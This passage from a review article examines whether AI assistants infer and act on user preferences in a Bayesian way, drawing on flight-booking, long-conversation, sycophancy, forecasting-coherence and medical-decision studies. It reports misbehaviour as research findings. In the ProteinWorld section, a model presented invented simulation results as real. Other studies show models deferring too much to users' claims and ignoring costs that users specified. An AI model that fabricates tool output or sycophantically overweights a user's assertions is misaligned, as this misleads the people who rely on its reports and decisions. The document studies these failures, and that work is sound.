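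The models in the flight test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are best read as evidence about older models. Chain-of-thought prompting of a small model is also a poor guide to current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) returns to the flight task but uses the same small models that Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about as often as expected by chance. *Value of Information* (2026) reuses the flights in a study of communication that includes clarifying questions. Searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no rerun of the five-round test on that year's reasoning models, so how they would score is still unknown.

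### Guessing well without learning

Among real travellers, some of the 624 possible sets of tastes are more common than others. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, who first rated how much they cared about each feature and in which direction, and then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The off-the-shelf models predicted these people's choices well from the start but did not improve over the rounds.

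The likely explanation is that people's tastes are predictable. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, and a model can learn from its training text that people generally do. To check this, Qiu and colleagues looked only at the simulated users whose preferences matched ones that participants had stated. Gemma 2 9B scored about 60 per cent on this group, compared with 37 per cent on all the simulated users.

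The models' stated beliefs about travellers only partly support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues asked for these beliefs before showing the models any choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, but Gemma gave a high probability to "no preference" for every feature except the number of stops. Gemma may have relied on different assumptions when it made its recommendations.

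An assistant with a good prior can satisfy most of its users without learning anything about any of them. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe untrained models as falling back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Users with unusual tastes lose out. Among the simulated users, Gemma's final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between the user's preference and Gemma's stated prior, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy hardly varied with distance from its own prior. A test that reports only average satisfaction among ordinary users would miss this difference.

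The participants were also hard to predict because their choices matched their own stated preferences only 60 per cent of the time. To remove this inconsistency from the scoring, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on new sets of flights, where the correct answer was the flight that best fit each person's stated preferences. Gemma began as the most accurate of the assistants compared, ahead of the Bayesian Assistant with its uniform prior, but became less accurate as it saw more of the person's choices. Inconsistent choices could have contributed to this decline, but they can't fully explain it, because a version of Gemma fine-tuned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant saw the same choices and performed best by the end.

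### Preferences stated in conversation

Users also tell assistants what they want. If a traveller says "I can't stand layovers", the assistant has little left to infer about that preference, but it still has to remember the remark and apply it weeks later, when the traveller asks for a route to Lisbon without mentioning layovers.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested this with a benchmark called PrefEval. It covers 20 topics and conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Users state some preferences and only imply others, for instance by accepting or rejecting options the assistant has offered. Zhao and colleagues had 10 models write replies and also choose among prepared ones. In the default setting, accuracy fell below 10 per cent once a conversation went beyond 10 turns. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences reduced the drop.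 The models had more difficulty with implied preferences.

A general reminder carries no new information about θ, so a model that does better with one must already have been able to find and use the preference. A low score on stated preferences is therefore weak evidence that a model can't update its beliefs about a user. It may only show that the model doesn't use a known preference unless something in the request points to it. The models Zhao and colleagues tested are also no longer current.

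Benchmarks from 2026 require more inference and more sustained learning. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user expresses ten preferences in conversation, some explicitly and others more implicitly. Each user also has three more general preferences that the assistant can only infer from those ten. The benchmark contains 1,300 preference-query pairs. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of 60 user profiles 60 sessions of mathematics or programming, with up to 10 turns per session. The assistant has to produce a correct solution in the user's preferred style, and if it retains nothing between sessions, it has to learn that style again in each one.

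### Preferences that change

A model may give a wrong answer in a long conversation because it fails to recall what the user said, or because it recalls this correctly but doesn't account for a later change in the user's preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish these two causes. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 4,300 turns per user. From time to time, a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

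One of these users enjoys Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model must choose among five replies, including one that suits her current preference and one that suits her old one. The benchmark has 4,245 questions, and 59 per cent of them concern preferences that have changed.

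Li and colleagues tested 25 models on the full set. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the benchmark includes only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history. This removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge about people, so the benchmark largely avoids rewarding a good prior, as the flight test with human users did.

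When models answered wrongly, they chose the reply that matched the old preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average. An even spread across the four wrong replies would give 25 per cent, and all 25 models exceeded that. But the excess is small, and accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most errors on the full benchmark must therefore have other causes, such as failing to find the relevant remark among thousands of turns.

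The evidence that assistants fail to update is stronger when memory matters less. Li and colleagues also used shorter histories and tested preferences within two weeks of when the user last expressed them. The share of errors that matched the old preference rose from 38.2 per cent with long histories to 47.7 per cent in this test, and the gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences grew from 2.9 to 5.7 points.

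For 200 questions, the researchers deleted everything except the conversations that bore on the answer, then tested two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored 27.0 and 58.0 per cent, no better than the 28.5 and 63.5 per cent they scored with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Both models could use a new preference once the user had stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the same user's circumstances.

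A cautious Bayesian might also hesitate to make that inference. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after planned events. Only 17.5 per cent of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that every piece of news has changed what the user wants.

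However, the events in the benchmark seem clearer than that. Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked them to pick the current preference from five options. The majority chose the intended answer on 86.7 per cent of 60 questions. Many histories also contain later remarks that express the new preference, and a Bayesian agent would grow more confident with each one. But the models' accuracy did not consistently rise when the new preference came up more often than the old one.

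Neither training models to reason nor searching the history for relevant turns solved the problem. Among the OpenAI models in the full test, those trained to reason chose the outdated reply in 28.7 per cent of their errors, compared with 29.9 per cent for the others. Replacing the full history with the ten turns that a search program rated most relevant made every model tested this way less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 43 per cent. Such programs look for text that resembles the question, so they can miss a conversation about becoming a chief executive when the question is about being respected or liked.

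### Moving too far on what a user says

An assistant that learns too little from a user's choices and circumstances can still give too much weight to what the user asserts. Researchers call excessive deference to a user's views sycophancy, and they often measure it by counting how many answers a model changes when the user expresses a different opinion. This count can mislead because the user's opinion may be good evidence. A Bayesian standard helps because it specifies how much the model should change its beliefs in response.

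In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) derive such a standard from the model's own probabilities. Let X be an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, and E a new piece of information about it. They ask the model how probable X is, and how probable E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives P*, the posterior that follows from these answers. Answers of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, for example, give 0.73, as they did for the traveller who chose one cheap flight. They compare P* with the posterior the model gives when asked for it directly under three conditions: with no one's opinion in the prompt, with a third person predicting X, and with the user predicting X. If the model answers 0.73 when no one has expressed an opinion and 0.85 when the user predicts X, the user's prediction has raised its answer by 0.12.

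They applied this method to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. When they asked for probabilities directly, all six models moved further towards X when the user predicted it than when a third person did. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the average extra shift would turn a probability of 50 per cent into 76 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini's probabilities moved noticeably when someone expressed an opinion, but most of that movement also occurred when the person was not the user.

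Whether the user's opinion made a model less Bayesian depended on where the model had started. If its stated probability was already above P*, the opinion pushed it further away, and if it was below P*, the opinion tended to bring it closer. Atwell and colleagues regard the second result as right for the wrong reason. The two effects can also cancel out in an average. GPT-4o mini's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.012 overall, but it grew by 0.097 where the model had already moved too far and shrank by 0.104 where it had moved too little.

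One weakness of the measure is that P* accounts for E but not for the opinion itself. If the user knows something the model doesn't, the correct probability may lie above P*, and some of the movement that the measure counts as error is then justified. Comparing the user with a third person solves this problem only if the two are equally well informed.

Suppose a traveller says that they want the fastest route and that forty minutes is enough time to change planes. They are the best authority on what they want, but they may be wrong about the connection time. The tasks in *BASIL* involve claims like the one about connection time. The results show that models can give a claim extra weight merely because the user made it, but they don't show whether models over-update about what the user wants.

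Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. It fits better with the idea that they treated the user's claim as evidence and gave it too much weight.

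If so, a model could become less sycophantic by updating less on everything. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a set of questions, half of which the model had initially answered wrongly. For those questions, the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to adopt the same answers when they came from a source described as reliable (27 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5).

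Bayes' rule can require a much sharper distinction between sources. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a rival answer 0.1, and that when the model's answer is correct and the source is wrong, the source names this rival half the time. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, its support for the rival multiplies the rival's odds relative to the model's answer by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds go from 8 to 1 against the rival to 2.25 to 1 in its favour, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2. The odds are still 4 to 1 against the rival, so the model should keep its answer.

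Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models with a posterior of this kind, so their figures don't show how much either model should have changed its answers. Opus 5 might have been more confident in its original answers, which would partly justify changing them less. But differences in confidence between models can't explain how the same model changed when Shapira and colleagues instructed it not to be sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources as well as from the user, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four newer models). These experiments concerned facts, not preferences. If the same connection holds for preferences, instructions that make an assistant less likely to change its answers about facts could also make it slower to accept a user's correction about what they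 want.

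## Whether beliefs formed in conversation obey Bayes' rule and guide action

Learning what a user wants is one case of updating a probability on new evidence in a conversation. If language models are generally bad at such updating, that could by itself explain the flat scores in the flight test. Otherwise, the cause must be something else, perhaps what the models assume about users or a failure to treat a user's choices as evidence. Researchers have tested updating in general with coins, quiz questions, invented proteins, criminal trials and card games.

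### Forecasts that predict their own revision

One test of Bayesian updating only compares a forecaster's predictions with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and a forecaster initially considers every bias equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The first forecast is 1/2, and one head raises it to 2/3. On the next toss, the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, raising the forecast to 3/4, or tails with probability 1/3, lowering it to 1/2. The average of these two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current forecast.

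A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Another forecaster might also give 2/3 after one head, but move to 0.9 after a second head and to 0.5 after a tail. Its expected next forecast is 0.77. Since it expects to become more confident in heads, it should be more confident already.

Bayesian prediction has the martingale property because a posterior, averaged over the possible next observations, gives back the current belief:

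Σ_x P(x | data) · P(θ | data, x) = P(θ | data).

The assistant in the earlier traveller example obeys this rule. It expects a cheap choice with probability 0.55, which would raise its belief in "price-minded" from 0.50 to 0.73, and a fast choice with probability 0.45, which would lower it to 0.22. The weighted average is 0.50. Forecasts of the next observation also obey the rule when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. In a series of coin tosses, for example, each toss then has the same chance of heads, and the forecast is the average of that chance under the posterior. Without exchangeability, even a perfect Bayesian's forecasts can break the rule. Someone who knows that a machine alternates heads and tails will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 for heads.

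Passing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is Bayesian. A forecaster that moves a fifth of the way towards each result also passes, because its expected moves up and down cancel. But if it starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, it ends at 0.48 after a head and then a tail, and at 0.52 after a tail and then a head. A Bayesian with exchangeable data would end at the same forecast in both cases.

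In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to language models, using artificial sequences drawn from simple distributions such as a biased coin or a bell curve. The models failed the test, and the researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that generating random numbers has little to do with how people use these models. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view, and calculated the exact probability it gave each option at every step. On average, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had produced independently beforehand removed most of the drift.

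A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The "evidence" in their test was also the model's own output, which contains no new information about the world, so the drift shows that the model's predictions are unstable more than that it misreads evidence. The instability is still a concern for assistants because it occurs within the first five steps, and a user may never give more than five clues.

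The same principle applies to a single fact the model has not yet learned. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but would give 50 per cent if the patient smoked and 20 per cent if not, and considers smoking and not smoking equally likely. The last two estimates average 35 per cent rather than 30, so the three answers conflict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this check on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The language models' answers typically conflicted by substantially more than those of a simple statistical model trained on reference probabilities for the same tasks, and no language model was consistently the most coherent.

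### Bets that lose whatever happens

Another way to find incoherent beliefs is to bet against them. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the first happens and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. They would pay $1.10 for both tickets and get back $1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees such a loss a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities break the axioms of probability.

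Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave to questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

- An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to one. In separate chats, Gemini gave 35 per cent to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan by a certain date and 88 per cent to China not doing so.
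- A harder condition should never be more probable than an easier one. Gemini gave 60 per cent to Russia controlling at least 70 per cent of Donbass and 80 per cent to its controlling at least 75 per cent.
- Two descriptions of one event should get the same probability. Gemini gave 3 per cent to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and 10 per cent to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

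When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma, and it also fell markedly for Qwen.

Some of the incoherence between chats may be noise that would also appear if the identical question were asked twice, because Filbry and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and counted any discrepancy, however small, as a violation. Some of the paired wordings also aren't quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule without striking it down. Within a single chat, a model can read its earlier answer of 0.35 and subtract it from one, so it may give coherent answers without holding a stable belief. This suggests that an assistant's belief about a user won't reliably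 stay the same from one chat to the next unless something records it.

### Computing a posterior on request

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so Filbry and colleagues then compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation. Their first task was 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. The model asked yes-or-no questions, kept a list of candidate animals, and judged how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. Nobody knows the true probability of every answer for every animal, so the researchers used the model's own estimates for the calculation. They asked it how likely each answer was for each animal, then multiplied these probabilities together by Bayes' rule. The test therefore measures internal consistency, meaning whether a model's judgements of the whole history agree with its judgements of the separate answers.

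ProteinWorld, built for the second task, generates fictional proteins that no model can have seen in training. Each of its five worlds has eight kinds of protein, eight hidden attributes and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and the rule that turns attributes into experimental results. The model then chooses experiments and states a posterior over the eight proteins after each result. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on each other nonlinearly and the results are noisy, so no formula gives the exact posterior and the reference posterior comes from simulation.

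To score a posterior, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_θ p(θ) · log( p(θ) ÷ q(θ) ),

where p is the Bayesian posterior and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree and becomes very large when the model all but rules out something that is still possible. They also ran a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments, and compared how much probability it and the model ended up giving to the true answer.

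Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B) diverged from Bayes' rule on both tasks after a few experiments. By the end, each gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the Bayesian program did. The older models did no better than chance on the proteins, while the newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability. In one example with four proteins, the exact posterior after one experiment was 0.967 for the leading protein and 0.033 for the runner-up. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, which are odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1.

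The three newer models have a reasoning mode. With it switched on, Gemma 4 31B reproduced 0.967 and 0.033 exactly. On simple ProteinWorld, the divergence of all three models fell almost to zero and stayed there regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before the last step. In 20 Questions the improvement was smaller but still large, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, models kept checking a posterior for thousands of tokens after they had computed it correctly.

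Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, which it could not run. It then reported invented results as though it had run one. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations. When they gave it a tool for running Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and used the output. The table shows one example with four proteins. Its last row is calculated from the figures above it, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the study.

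| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Divergence from reference | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | below 0.01 |

The two zeros in the fourth column are more serious than they look, because no later evidence can raise them. Not every model invented tool output. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation.

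### When the prompt does not supply the likelihood

These results rule out an inability to apply Bayes' rule as the explanation for poor preference inference in current models that can reason and run code. But a model could get every protein right in ProteinWorld and still never begin to infer a user's preferences. The ProteinWorld prompt contains the hypotheses, the prior, the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and a request for a posterior, and it labels the results as evidence. A user who books a cheap flight supplies none of this. The assistant has to notice that the choice is informative, think of the tastes that might explain it, decide how consistently people act on such tastes, and then use the answer in the next booking without anyone asking for a probability.

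Other experiments give the model less help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. A model playing the court received the evidence over three rounds and had to convict or acquit. The prompt did not indicate how strong any piece was, so the model had to judge for itself, for example, how much weight to give a witness's claim that the defendant tore a banknote from her hand. By default, the models became more willing to convict as the evidence grew stronger, and the order of the evidence mattered only partly. For trials with roughly independent evidence, Cheng and colleagues also calculated approximate Bayesian posteriors. The stated beliefs of large models such as GPT-5 correlated moderately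 with these posteriors, and those of small models correlated less well.

A moderate correlation is hard to interpret because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the strengths of evidence used in the calculation. A court that updated perfectly would still appear to make errors if it found a witness less convincing than Gemini did. Cheng and colleagues also found that large models could follow other rules when prompted, such as giving too much weight to the prior, so the models' roughly Bayesian behaviour is a default that instructions can change.

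Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models without giving them the likelihood, on a task where the right answer was still known. Each prompt contained a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. The models were not told that only the number of features present mattered. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort made no serious errors. With five features, even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less accurate, mainly because they estimated the probability badly.

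Some of this loss may have a cause other than faulty updating. The measured errors shrank when Sun and colleagues recalculated the correct answers on the assumption that it matters which features are present, not just how many. The models' answers were probably based on a different relationship between features and outcome from the one the experimenters intended. An assistant can misjudge a user in the same way, by reasoning correctly from a mistaken model of that user.

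### Long interactions

Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whenever it arrives. In the flight example, a cheap choice multiplies the odds that the user is price-minded by 2.7, whether it comes on the second trip or the fifteenth. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models follow this rule in games against opponents with hidden characteristics. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model must work out which of two types its opponent is. The other games were a form of poker with hidden cards and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

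The study compared the change in the model's log-odds after each move with the change that Bayes' rule required, and calculated the correlation between the two across many games. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the correlation declined as the games went on, both for the beliefs the models stated and for beliefs read from their internal states. The internal beliefs began closer to Bayes' rule but lost more than half of their initial correlation by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's updates to its internal beliefs were about the right size in early rounds but too small later.

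Under-updating late in a conversation would make an assistant slow to respond when a user corrects it. But part of the decline in updating could come from how it is measured. After a user makes five cheap choices in a row, the odds that they are price-minded are about 135 to 1, a probability of 0.993. A model that reports 0.99 from then on will appear not to update on new evidence, although its answers are only slightly wrong.

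In ProteinWorld, the divergence stayed near zero over six experiments. The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with how long the models could reason before answering than with the length of the conversations. In the simplest game, Sobotka and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter, so they could not recalculate the posterior from the full history, as a reasoning model does. ProteinWorld's conversations were also short, and its evidence came as clearly labelled results. Neither study shows how well a reasoning model updates its beliefs over hundreds of ordinary messages.

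### From stated beliefs to decisions

A correct belief helps a user only if the assistant acts on it. In the simplest game Sobotka and colleagues used, the prompt gave the payoffs for every pair of actions, so the models could find the best reply to any belief about the opponent with simple arithmetic. They often failed to choose that reply. They would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games by choosing the best reply to the beliefs read from their internal states, and the pattern was the same for their stated beliefs. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34 per cent of the distance between random and optimal play. The models fell short partly because they preferred one action letter over the other. Writing the belief into the prompt changed what they did but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

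In medicine, missing an illness and treating a healthy patient are different kinds of error, and a model may weigh them in its own way, so nobody can look up its payoffs. Yamin and colleagues therefore devised two tests that assume nothing about those weights. They asked for a probability of illness in one chat and for a decision (ill, not ill, or no diagnosis) in another.

Their first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to decide. If a model gives a group of patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and those it then diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The second test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. To keep the tests from being trivial, the weights can depend only on the decision and the patient's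 true condition, not on each patient's other details.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, some by much more than others. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated the requirement in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever in children. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated beliefs are imperfect but informative summaries of what drives their decisions.

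*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by treating each answer as a noisy reading of an underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. A statistical model then estimated one number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

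For the most capable models, this number predicted the correct order of 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of held-out answers (chance is 50 per cent) and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those answers. Representing the belief with two numbers did not improve the predictions. Less capable models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's stated probability measured its inferred belief relatively well, especially in capable models.

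Sun and colleagues split the loss from a bad decision into a part due to the belief and a part due to the action. For example, suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed case has a loss of 7, so raising the alarm is right whenever the probability exceeds 0.3. The true probability is 0.4, but the model's stated probability is 0.2. Acting on 0.2 means staying silent, which has an expected loss of 2.8, while raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1.8. The difference of 1.0 is the part due to the belief. If the model raises the alarm anyway, it makes the right decision, but not one that follows from its stated belief. The part due to the action is then −1.0, and the total is zero.

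GPT-5.5 without reasoning lost a lot through the second part even on the easiest problems. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. It made the choice that the probability implied in 87 to 90 per cent of cases without reasoning, and reliably with medium reasoning. So when a reasoning model's decision conflicts with the belief it stated elsewhere, the more likely cause is that it formed a different belief the second time. The incoherence that Filbry and colleagues found between chats fits this explanation, as does Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's inferred belief changes meaningfully while it reasons.

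Training can also improve a model's stated probabilities much more than its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B with artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions requested in a separate chat improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. An assistant trained only to make recommendations that users like could similarly get better at recommending without becoming able to report what it believes about those users.

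### Acting on a user's costs

An assistant must act on the user's preferences as well as its own beliefs, and the simplest way to test this is to state those preferences as numbers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on medical tasks like those in their earlier study. Sun and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that models "tend to revert to their own preferences" when a user specifies others.

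They collect a model's probabilities and decisions for many patients, then find the relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision that best explain the decisions. Next they tell the model which penalties to use and estimate the penalties again from its new decisions. Suppose its original decisions imply that a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness when the probability exceeds one third. If the user says a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should fall to one sixth. A model that continues to clear a patient with a one-in-four chance of illness is still using penalties close to its original ones, even if it can repeat the user's instruction perfectly.

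Yamin and colleagues report that every model they tested struggled to adopt the costs it was given and to describe the costs that its own decisions implied. Their experiment compares decisions made with and without the instruction to use the given costs, and it supports the claim that models don't fully take on a user's stated costs. Sun and colleagues use the word "revert", which suggests that a model first adopts a user's preferences and then slides back. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't follow any model over the course of a conversation.

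Set side by side, the studies seem to disagree about whether models act on what they believe, but they define success differently.

| Study | Whose costs or payoffs judge the decision | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobotka and colleagues | the rules of the game | earning as much as the belief allows | large shortfall, with one-letter answers in the simplest game |
| Yamin and colleagues, on stated beliefs | any fixed costs that fit the model's decisions | decisions add nothing to the stated probability and move with it | small failures in the strongest models |
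| Smolin and Wilder | mostly the model's own, estimated from its answers | one number predicts the other answers | high in capable models, low in others |
| Sun and colleagues | costs in the prompt | choosing the cheapest action | perfect on easy problems with reasoning, poor without |
| Yamin and colleagues, on costs | costs set by the user | decisions imply the user's costs | all models struggled |

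The two most favourable designs, in the second and third rows, largely let the model decide how bad each kind of error is. A doctor who always worries too much about missed illnesses would pass both. A model can therefore act consistently on its beliefs and still serve preferences other than the user's, which is the failure that matters for an assistant.

Smolin and Wilder's results seem better than those of Yamin and colleagues, who describe models struggling to adopt a user's costs. Smolin and Wilder also gave models explicit instructions, in the form of a probability threshold, a pair of costs or the odds of a bet. The most capable models responded predictably, even to a form of instruction that the statistical model had not been fitted to. But the formula behind the predictions includes an adjustable shift, estimated from the language model's other decisions. If a language model was told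 to act when the probability exceeded one third but consistently waited until one half, the shift could absorb much of the discrepancy and the language model would still count as predictable. Yamin and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a failure to adopt the user's costs. The studies also tested different ranges of models, which may matter because Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models are much less likely to contradict themselves when the same decision is worded differently.

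Both studies make the assistant's task easier than usual, because users seldom put a number on how bad an outcome would be. A traveller might say only that a meeting is important. The assistant then has to infer from those few words how much missing it would matter, and use that estimate when booking. An error at either step can look to an observer as if the assistant didn't care about the meeting.

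## When assistants ask and when they guess

An assistant that can't tell how much a meeting matters to a traveller could ask, but the question would interrupt the traveller and delay the booking. Testing whether language models ask at the right times requires a general way to calculate an answer's expected benefit before the assistant hears it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information (VOI) is the outcome the assistant can expect if it hears the answer before acting, minus the expected outcome of the best action it could take now:

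VOI = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[U(a, θ) | y] − max_a E[U(a, θ)].

Here y is a possible answer, a is an action, and U(a, θ) is the utility of that action for a user with preference θ. In both terms, the assistant picks the best action it can, and in the first term it picks after hearing the answer. The formula leaves out the utility lost by asking, so the assistant should ask when the VOI is greater than that loss.

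Suppose booking the right flight has a utility of 1 for the traveller and booking the wrong one has a utility of 0. After seeing the traveller choose a cheap flight once, the assistant believes with probability 0.73 that the traveller is price-minded. Booking the cheap flight without asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.73. If the assistant asks and gets a fully reliable answer, it will always book the right flight, so the answer raises expected utility by 0.27. After two cheap choices, the probability is 0.88 and the gain from an answer is only 0.12. If asking reduces utility by 0.2, the assistant should ask after one cheap choice but not after two.

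An answer is worth less when it is less reliable. If the traveller's answer were correct only 90 per cent of the time, its value after one cheap choice would fall from 0.27 to 0.17, and the assistant should guess instead of asking.

The consequences of a mistake matter as much as its probability. If p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, and d is the difference in utility between a right and a wrong booking, a reliable answer from the traveller is worth (1 − p) · d. Suppose a right booking has a utility of 1. If the traveller can exchange a wrong ticket with some trouble, a wrong booking might have a utility of 0.7, so d is 0.3. If the ticket is non-refundable and the traveller has to buy another, a wrong booking might have a utility of −1, so d is 2.

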